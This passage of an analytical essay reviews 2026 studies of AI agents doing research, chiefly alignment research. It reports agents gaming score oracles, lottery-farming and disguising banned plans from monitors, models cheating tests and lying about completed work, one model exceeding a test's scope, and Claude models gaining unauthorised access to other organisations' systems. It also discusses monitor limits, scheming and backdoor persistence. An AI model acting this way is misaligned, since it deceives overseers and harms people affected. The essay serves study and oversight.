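A simple model could easily beat a broken network, so the 22.4% is little evidence of whether it would beat a working one. Disclosing the fault warns readers of this, but finding out requires repairing the network.

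Disclosing a flaw is the right response when fixing it is impossible or would take too many resources. If the laboratory in the honesty experiment has the resources to train only one small model, the agent should say so and limit its claim to that model. Retraining one forecasting network takes few resources, so a caveat is a poor substitute for retraining it.

The caveat's position also matters. The forecasting report gave the 22.4% figure in its abstract but retracted it in the review section. A later agent that copied the abstract into its notes would record the figure without the warning.

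### Referees that see only the text

The journal run by agents in the 936-agent study collected 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Maier describes a test of the journal's text-only referees, which read a paper but not its code or data. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions openly described the limitation. The journal's agent editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

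An objection from these referees was therefore almost no help in telling broken drafts from corrected ones. If half of all drafts were broken, a draft that drew an objection would have an 11/21 (52%) chance of being broken. Authors would also gain little from disclosing a weakness, since disclosed weaknesses drew the objection almost as often as hidden ones.

The referees weren't necessarily wrong about the corrected drafts, because disclosing a limitation doesn't fix it. A referee has to judge separately whether the evidence is strong and whether the claims go beyond it. An objection that only names the limitation doesn't distinguish a weak but honest paper from a misleading one.

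All 21 text-only judge set-ups that the study tested also failed a check with scrambled text. Scrambling a paper's words destroys its argument, so a judge that doesn't notice may be responding to vocabulary or length. Maier doesn't say what counted as a pass, or whether the 21 included the two Gemini models that compared agent papers with human preprints. But those two also saw only text, so the agents' 2-point lead for rigour deserves less confidence.

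It also weakens the case for research systems whose developers cite AI reviews. Pfister reports that ScientistTwo's papers averaged 7.5 out of 10 from one AI reviewer and 5.7 from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, above the averages for accepted papers at two leading conferences. The Stanford tool also recommended accepting early drafts in the shadow evaluations. Comparing its scores with those it gives human papers corrects for general leniency, but not for a preference for AI-written text. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites evidence that models favour their own outputs and that text hidden in a submission can manipulate their reviews.

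Human referees also miss many errors. The survey describes a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two of the eight weaknesses that researchers had planted in a manuscript, and 16% found none. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors. The agents' rate of 11 out of 16 is higher, but the papers and flaws were very different, and a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

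Adding more AI referees may not help much. The text-only referees missed 5 of 16 flaws, or 31%. Two such referees would both miss about 10% of flaws if their errors were independent, but still 31% if they always missed the same flaws. Maier reports that the agents did share blind spots, because many ran on the same families of models. Torres summarises a similar problem from a protein-design competition, where Yue Shen's team made one agent a separate reviewer. This helped, but the reviewer shared some of the other agents' assumptions.

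### A limit of the model, or a review with no consequences?

Agents may leave flaws uncorrected because of a limit of the language models, as Fei and colleagues believe, or because the scaffold never requires them to act on the review.

Agents can act on errors when their instructions call for it. In the shadow evaluations, the main agents caught all five known cases of misreporting by their subagents. Five is a small sample, and an agent that caught only 55% of such errors would still catch all five about one time in 20. The count also excludes any errors that both the main agent and the researchers missed. It may also be easier to reject a subagent's number than to abandon days of one's own work. Still, these agents found errors and kept them out of the final paper, and they used the same model that left severe flaws in 84 of its 100 runs for Fei and colleagues.

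*The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) describes a system whose controller checks the work against a rubric at every stage. Its ablations suggest that reliable research depends on how the system coordinates its agents as well as on the underlying model. Coordination covers much more than these checks, so the ablations don't show that binding reviews caused the improvement. SAGE comes closer to testing the effect of binding reviews, because a fixed rule determines what happens after each diagnosis of a failed experiment. It obtained more usable measurements than the single-critique version, but its papers still scored badly.

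The strongest evidence for a limit in the models is the repeat of the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the agent stopped with time and money left, the scaffold had another copy of the model review the paper, then gave the agent the review and set it to work again. The agent still failed in much the same way. This was a single run, and the loop required the agent to keep working but not to fix what the reviewer had criticised. But together with the Opus runs, the result suggests that sending an agent more reviews won't make it rethink a poor design.

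Each explanation probably accounts for a different kind of failure. These agents can easily retrain a broken baseline, so when they don't, it's probably because nothing requires them to. Replacing a failed research design takes an idea that the agent may not have. Fei and colleagues similarly say that a scaffold can block a report if the result is labeled uninterpretable in the report's own review, but can't flag an alternative hypothesis that the agent never considered.

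An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would take a set of nearly finished projects and plant one fatal flaw and several minor ones in each, leaving some projects sound for comparison. The same model would then finish every project under three sets of rules:

| Rules | What happens after the self-review |
|---|---|
| Advisory | The scaffold accepts the report whatever the review says |
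| Revision | The agent is told to revise and has time and money to do so, but may submit regardless |
| Binding | A separate checker refuses the report until the agent repairs the flaw or withdraws the claim |

Because the researchers would know where the flaws were, they could record whether the agent found the fatal flaw, whether it ranked that flaw above the minor ones, and whether it repaired it. If the main problem is the scaffold, most agents should repair the flaw as soon as the rules ask for a revision. If the main problem is the model, they should keep adding caveats under the revision rules, and withdraw claims under the binding rules even when they have the resources to repair the flaw.

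Binding rules could also make self-reviews milder, since an agent that reports a severe flaw creates more work for itself. The researchers should therefore score the reviews against the planted flaws and count how many sound projects the checker blocked. They would need about 60 flawed projects under each set of rules to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of uncorrected flaws from 82.5% to 60%. They should also run each model in at least two scaffolds, such as Claude Code and Codex, since Fei and colleagues ran each model in only one.

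## Agents doing alignment research: what the runs produced

The honesty experiment is a small piece of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to tell whether they do. Laboratories are short of researchers, so they want agents to do more of this work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have far more promising ideas than people to pursue them, and that every hour a person spends on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on the vaguer ones that most need human judgment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, adds that AI models already help to build their successors, so alignment research has to keep pace.

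Some alignment work is easier to hand over to agents than the rest. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides it into three types: running experiments, working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and making a particular system behave better. Designing benchmarks belongs to the second type, and Cotton-Barratt says it is often the hardest part of an empirical project. In most of the runs below, people had designed the benchmarks before the agents started.

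### Weak teachers and strong students

People may one day have to train models that know more than they do, using judgments that are sometimes wrong. Researchers imitate this situation with two language models. A small model, the teacher, labels the training examples and makes some mistakes. A stronger model, the student, learns from those labels, and the challenge is to get it to do better than its teacher.

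The measure of success is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student would reach if it learned from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.23. One that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

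The accuracies in this example are invented, but the two PGRs are the project's main results. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, and shared their findings and code as they went. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without those suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the researchers' score.

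Some of the successful methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them with smaller adjustments, and scored 0.68.

The comparison with humans somewhat favors the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. But an agent-hour cost only about $22, so a laboratory could easily pay for many more.

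### How the agents raised PGR without solving the problem

Wen and colleagues removed all the labels from the agents' working environments and tried to remove patterns in the data that revealed the answers. The agents still found several ways to cheat, none of which the researchers had predicted.

On a maths dataset, where the student has to judge whether an answer is correct, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. On a coding dataset, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked. These tricks produce correct labels, but they would work just as well without a teacher, so the results are not evidence about learning from a weak one.

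Other tricks exploited the scoring service, which agents could use as often as they liked. An agent would submit its predictions, change one, and submit them again. If PGR rose, the new label was correct, and if it fell, the old one was. Agents used this to get the answers to the five test examples they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work, which was too low to be practical. At any practical limit, agents continued the tricks but used their submissions more carefully.

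Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries. The winning score of 0.97 still partly reflects luck because, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, unlimited scoring in effect turned their test set into one for choosing between methods. The score is therefore probably a little too high, and results on other data are better evidence.

The researchers tested two of the methods found on the chat data in this way. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which are much poorer for code.

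The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects it accordingly. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because they used a simple way of extracting the model's preferences. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues list it with a PGR of 0.78, below another at 0.93. They report no production test of the higher-scoring methods, and one failed attempt with a weaker method is weak evidence about whether the best ones would work at that scale.

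### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents problems closer to the ones companies have to fix in their products. The problems were ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method to reduce it. They trained small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

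Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on each benchmark was how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the training closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, so they couldn't do well by improving only the easiest benchmark. Scores of 80%, 80% and 10%, for example, have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%, and a single benchmark with no improvement makes the geometric mean zero.

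Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They checked that the labels were right, that the benchmark differed from other benchmarks for the same failure, and that bad responses showed the target behaviour and not just confusion about the test. The benchmark also had to finish in about half an hour. Reading 25 examples would catch a badly broken benchmark, but if 5% of the labels were wrong, more than a quarter of such samples would contain no wrong labels.

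The set-up also guarded against several errors described earlier. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it couldn't change the paper once the results were in. One AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Another rejected code that differed materially from the paper. Fei and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in most of the runs they audited.

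Anthropic reports that the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The most independent test used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model scores the worst of it from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard:

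| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the audit came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, the winner did no better in the audit than a mid-ranked method, and the method near the bottom made the model more deceptive even though it had slightly improved the benchmark scores. The winner closed 82% of the gap on the deception benchmarks but moved the audit score only about 28% of the way to 1, though the two scales aren't strictly comparable. For prompt injection, the corresponding audit figure was 86%. Chen and colleagues warn that four methods per failure are too few to show whether the gains level off.

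### What the fixes did to other abilities

Anthropic's claim that the methods improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities" is too strong. The researchers rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop on tests of general knowledge, school maths or instruction-following. But with 200 or 300 questions per test, this check could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points.

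Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but if the methods had no effect, all ten scores would drop only about once in a thousand times, or somewhat more often because several of the comparisons share an untrained model. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

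A model can also look safer by refusing harmless requests. In a separate week-long run, twelve agents worked on ten safety problems at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring submission reached 48 out of 100, but it failed a check for excessive refusals. The best submission that passed every check scored 21.6, less than half as much.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours of searching to overtake it.

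On deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for six human proposals. The best human proposal did much better than the human average, and Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of it.

The humans couldn't test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The deception entries suggest that testing mattered more than ideas. The best human proposal and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked neutrally, and they differed mainly in their refinements. When the researchers started 30 new agent runs from the human ideas, the results were about the same as in runs without them.

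### Cheating, and a test on a stronger model

An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent was lottery-farming, or rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the monitor that had to approve it. Some attempts involved more than one of these. The disguised plans go well beyond honest error. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard. It was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, and the researchers didn't select it.

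The true rate may be higher because the monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning. Anthropic expects that future models may do so less reliably.

In an early study of a harder case, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. But in this experiment the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Chen and colleagues also caution that the ten failures they measured are only part of alignment.

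The paper's first title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the limitations the paper describes. Agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, and they can't try hundreds of fixes when a failure appears only after days of work. The study also didn't check whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

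### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact, which works on AI safety, has tried agents on looser tasks. In its three case studies from 2026, four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard, usually for about 16 hours. Each submission contained a hypothesis and a result, and a hidden evaluation scored it. A run produced a couple of hundred submissions.

One task was to teach a model bundles of arbitrary associations, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing parts of a bundle and remain coherent. Three agents lost focus during the run, although the score rose steadily and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, thought all the agents had stayed focused. One abandoned its own run to copy a competitor, and another started optimising directly against the hidden evaluation. The third decided that the score was mostly noise near the top and submitted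 more than ten near-duplicates in a row. It explained that the final ranking would use its best score, and that without a competition it would have stopped much earlier. The run still produced useful work.

Another task was to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular input) that would survive later training. The agents got the maximum score almost immediately. They then devised stronger attacks on their own backdoors as a harder test, and eventually found a way to make the backdoors last. This was the most successful of the three runs. When Arcadia repeated it with one agent fewer, the new team also concluded that the metric was saturated and built harder tests.

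The agents' reports became very difficult to read as the run went on. One late submission had a title beginning "Held-out data point: meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". The rest of the title indicates that the agent was filling in the last cell of a two-by-two factorial comparison to isolate the effect of one component. A careful researcher would want this design, but a person would have to learn vocabulary specific to the run to recognise it.

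The third task went badly. The agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community, and AI judges scored the drafts. The agents found that the same text could score 5.75 once and 3.0 another time, so they kept resubmitting it. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed.

Arcadia's researchers tried to stop this by asking the agents to try new things, changing how the score was calculated, and supplying a better starting draft written by a person. Each time, the agents briefly tried something else, found that their score didn't improve, and returned to lottery-farming. They gave their original instruction to maximise the score priority over the later ones. The task may also have encouraged lottery-farming, since an order to argue for a fixed conclusion could suggest that honest research wasn't expected. A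 second run with a different Claude model and no interventions went much the same way.

### Asking an agent what it is doing

Arcadia noticed many of these episodes through a check-in. The researchers copy an agent's conversation partway through a run and ask the copy what its goal is and whether it would behave differently if there were no competition. An AI judge then rates the answer and the agent's recent behaviour from 0 (the agent is optimizing only for the measurement) to 100 (it is pursuing what the researcher wanted).

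Check-ins also revealed good work that people had missed. The researcher had dismissed the entire second blog-post run. But one agent in it, after restarting with an empty context, had stopped resubmitting drafts and collected data from an online forum. It went back to trying to raise its score as soon as it lost first place.

A check-in is still a self-report, so an agent that wanted to hide its cheating could lie. The question about competition also hints at the answer the researcher suspects, so even an agent that was working honestly might agree that it would behave differently. It is safest to treat a low rating as a reason to read that agent's submissions, which record what it did, whatever it says about its motives. Arcadia hasn't measured how often check-ins miss cheating or raise false alarms.

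### When a measurable target helped

Arcadia's researchers conclude that their best runs are those in which agents don't prioritise raising a score. The evidence for this is weak, because the backdoor and blog-post tasks differed in much more than their metrics, and Wen and Chen's agents succeeded by raising scores.

A better explanation may be how agents could gain the next point:

| Runs | How the score helped | Where it came apart from the question |
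|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | Rewarded large, real gains on new data | Agents could get answers without the teacher |
| Ten alignment failures | Combined several benchmarks, with checks on side effects | Higher scores near the top brought little or no further gain in audits |
| Associations | Rewarded steady progress | Noise decided the ranking near the top |
| Backdoors | Confirmed quickly that the first methods worked | It was too easy, so agents built harder tests |
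| Blog post | Hardly at all | Resubmitting paid better than new evidence |

While large improvements were available, doing the research was a good way for agents to raise their score. Once those improvements ran out, agents could still raise a noisy score by repeating attempts until one scored well by chance, but they couldn't raise a saturated score this way. This would explain why the backdoor agents turned to harder questions and the blog-post agents didn't, although three tasks are too few to confirm it.

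The best-controlled evidence concerns how many benchmarks a team works with. Chen and colleagues had one team reduce prompt injection using a single benchmark. The team's winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Three teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark (a test of resistance to prompts designed to get around safety training), and their winning methods brought almost no average improvement on the benchmarks the teams hadn't seen.

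Despite the backdoor run, agents can't yet be relied on to design a good target themselves. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks for research agents over ten rounds of revision. In a single run where Muse Spark chose everything, including the topic, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the resulting benchmark, so it was too easy to be useful. For a benchmark about whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms, Opus 5 scored 83 on the version Muse Spark built from a person's one-sentence brief, and 66 on the version it built from a person's detailed instructions and sources. Arcadia's agents had an easier job, because people had already chosen the question, which was whether a backdoor survives further training. To make the test harder, the agents only had to attack their own backdoors more strongly.

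## The argument that automated alignment research could mislead

The benchmark that Muse Spark designed on its own was obviously too easy, but other mistakes in alignment research may be much harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argued in May 2026 that honest research agents could persuade a laboratory that a dangerous model is safe, and that thorough human reviewers could miss the mistake.

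The argument concerns a plan in which each generation of agents helps to check the next. Researchers first confirm that Agent 0 isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden aim). Agent 0 then gathers evidence about Agent 1, Agent 1 about Agent 2, and so on, with people handing over more of the work each time. Every round ends in an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of evidence into a judgement of how likely the next model is to be safe. This could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's opinion. It should be calibrated, so that about 99% of the models rated 99% likely to be safe are safe.

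The plan could also fail because an early agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to make the next model safe and the laboratory knows it. Bowkis and colleagues set both aside. They are concerned with a laboratory that is wrong and confident, and their case has five premises:

1. Nobody can directly measure whether an advanced model is safe, so researchers have to infer it from proxies.
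2. People are systematically bad at judging such inferences.
3. Training agents on human approval therefore teaches them to produce convincing work, which may be wrong.
4. The errors that remain are harder to spot than those of human researchers.
5. Waiting for later events to expose the errors isn't safe.

### Inferring safety from proxies

Researchers can't give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does, so they rely on proxies such as honesty tests, readings of the model's internal signals, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw. Capability research is easier in this respect, because a company that wants a model to write better code can measure how well it writes code.

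This argument is convincing for catastrophic behaviour but less so for ordinary misbehaviour, which testers sometimes observe directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of hacking skills in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on.

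Even direct observations need interpreting. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the test. These explanations lead to very different predictions about how the models would behave outside a test.

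Bowkis and colleagues call this kind of interpretation a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria for success, unlike a crisp task such as proving a theorem. People can still be good at fuzzy tasks. For example, almost anyone can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define what a bus looks like. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a model's general behaviour and combining the results of many related studies.

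There is good evidence that such tasks are fuzzy. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the same difficulty with a different question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the non-public evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain.

It's harder to show that people's judgement is systematically flawed. Experts who disagree may only be making random errors, which tend to cancel out across many opinions, unlike a shared bias. Bowkis and colleagues take examples of shared bias from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and the field abandoned this idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.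 The example shows that a whole field can be wrong for decades, but not how often this happens, because it was hand-picked.

### Training agents to be convincing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch of agents' papers contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. The developer then trains the agents on the reviewers' verdicts, which removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones:

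| | Errors in the papers | Errors reviewers catch | Errors they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| After training | 55 | 9.5 | 45.5 |

The number of errors that get past review has fallen by only 9%, but the agents seem to have improved greatly because reviewers now catch 81% fewer errors. Training could even add subtle errors if those errors made the papers more persuasive.

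Bowkis and colleagues cite signs that current models misreport their work on hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. These figures cover only cases where the models couldn't succeed honestly, and they don't show that human approval taught the models to cheat or lie. Testers could measure the behaviour only because they knew the tasks were impossible.

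Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. The human experts in the shadow evaluations had no trouble rejecting both agents' papers. The premise is therefore mainly a prediction about harder work.

Besides training models on human approval, developers train them on tasks that a program can check, and some expect the resulting skills to carry over to fuzzy work. Models already write well, for example. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can grade writing reliably, so good writing is no evidence that models will learn to judge things that people misjudge. That is a fair reply to the example, but the skills could still carry over.

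### Are agents' errors harder to spot?

Human researchers make errors that reviewers miss, too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why agents' errors could be worse in this respect:

| Reason | How errors would escape | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation pressure | Training removes the errors that reviewers catch | Plausible, but they give no measurement of its size |
| Alien mistakes | Agents err in ways that reviewers don't think to check | Mainly hypothetical examples, such as the revealing file name |
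| Correlated research | Copies of one model repeat the same error | The 936 agents shared some blind spots |
| Research volume | People can't read all the results | Already true of some safety evidence |
| Arguments beyond human understanding | Reviewers can't follow the reasoning | None yet |

Most of the errors that audits have found in agents' experiments are familiar, such as missing baselines, leaked test data and exaggerated conclusions. This is only weak evidence against alien mistakes, because people drew up the lists of errors that the auditors looked for, and those lists wouldn't include an error that nobody would think of.

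The volume of research is already a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which a model had reached the open internet during testing or training. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, the same review would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. People can check a sample, but they have to trust the model's reading of the rest.

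None of this establishes that agents' errors are harder to find overall. Establishing it would require a test in which reviewers looked for errors in agents' papers and human papers on the same questions, and the researchers running the test knew where the errors were. Agents also keep far more complete records than most people, which should make some errors easier to find.

### Can later research correct the mistake?

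Science usually recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it, as happened when physicists eventually abandoned the aether. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this process works well where hypotheses are easy to test, but they worry that a laboratory might learn that its safety assessment was too optimistic only after deploying a model that causes a disaster.

In a lower-stakes case, Anthropic corrected an error in its search of transcripts for internet access. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which Anthropic published in July 2026. But the agent running the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. A much larger search then found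 no others as serious.

This error in real safety evidence had gone undetected. Anthropic corrected it within weeks, but only because an outside organisation wanted the data, and by then the incident was seven months old. Anthropic could still notify everyone affected, but a developer might not have that chance if its model could seize control of its computers.

The premise thus depends on how capable models are. While they are too weak to cause a catastrophe, a laboratory can still discover a wrong assessment in time to correct it, and should be looking for such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues themselves note that misaligned behaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because many state their intentions in their reasoning. Methods that work now may stop working on more capable models.

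### Ten correct papers and a wrong conclusion

An overall safety assessment can be wrong because a single study contains an error, such as a test meant to measure honesty that instead measures caution. If agents also design the measures that later agents optimise, a flaw in one measure will spread to every study that uses it. Even when every study is correct and its stated uncertainty is accurate, combining the studies can still produce a wrong assessment.

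Suppose a laboratory starts with even odds on whether a model is scheming, and its agents produce ten papers that each favour "not scheming" by 3 to 1. If the papers are independent, the combined odds that the model is not scheming are 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1.

Now suppose that all ten rest on one assumption, for example that the model can't tell when it is being tested. (Bowkis and colleagues' own example is a shared theory of how models form personas.) There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and if it is, every paper will look reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. For simplicity, let each test always give a reassuring result for a safe model. When the assumption holds, a scheming model passes a third of the time. The odds are then

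1 / (0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 10 to 1

This leaves a 9% chance that the model is scheming, instead of about one in 59,000. Adding papers barely helps:

| Papers | Odds if independent | Odds with the shared assumption | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 29% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 | 12% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 100 | About 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1 | 10 to 1 | 9% |

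The odds can never exceed 10 to 1, because a scheming model has at least a 10% chance of passing every test. The laboratory would do better to investigate the assumption. If one good study cut the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the odds would rise to about 100 to 1.

A perfect record can be a warning. If a safe model would pass each test only 90% of the time, and a scheming one 30%, each paper reporting a pass would still favour safety by 3 to 1. But ten passes out of ten would be somewhat surprising even for a safe model, and would suggest that the tests weren't working. The odds in favour of safety would then be only about 4 to 1, which leaves a 19% chance of scheming.

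Comparing papers two at a time can also miss correlations between their errors. For example, three studies might each have a 50% chance of being wrong, with the number of wrong studies always odd. Any two would be independent, since knowing that one is wrong reveals nothing about whether another is. Yet all three would be wrong together a quarter of the time, twice as often as if all three were independent.

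Bowkis and colleagues say such correlations arise because the agents share weights and training data, the human reviewers share biases, and the studies share methods and concepts. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study based on the assumption that models can't do this would fail at the same time.

The plan repeats the assessment for each generation, so the risk accumulates. If each of ten successive models had a 9% chance of scheming, given that the earlier ones were safe, the chance that at least one was scheming would be 61%.

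### An outside check on a real assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an overall safety assessment of this kind and shows how much such an assessment has to combine. The part on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment which nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". The report was written by Anthropic rather than by a team of research agents, so it can't show whether automation makes assessments worse.

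Four lines of evidence support that last claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the models in question, and an alignment assessment of the models themselves. Anthropic rates misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line of evidence separately. Together they could justify "very unlikely", but only if they don't all depend on the same assumption. One possible shared assumption is that models recognise tests no more often than Anthropic believes, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that this may be wrong. If it is wrong, the alignment assessment is weaker evidence, and so is the experience with earlier models if that evidence came from similar tests.

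METR (2026) had already raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that the model's awareness of being tested may have weakened the alignment assessment.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed the misalignment part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring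 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The difference in reasons matters more than the agreement about risk. If the models were safe because they had been trained well, the next generation might be safe too, but if they were safe only because they couldn't do much harm, the conclusion would no longer hold once models became more capable. A laboratory that kept the "low" rating without its reason would make the same mistake as an agent that copies "use by default" into its notes without recording why.

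Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test the reasoning but not gather new evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic's reading of the evidence in another part of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's staff had extensive non-public data this time. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative from the accompanying assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's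 research, so other researchers can't fully check how METR reached its conclusions.

### Human error, benchmarks and different models

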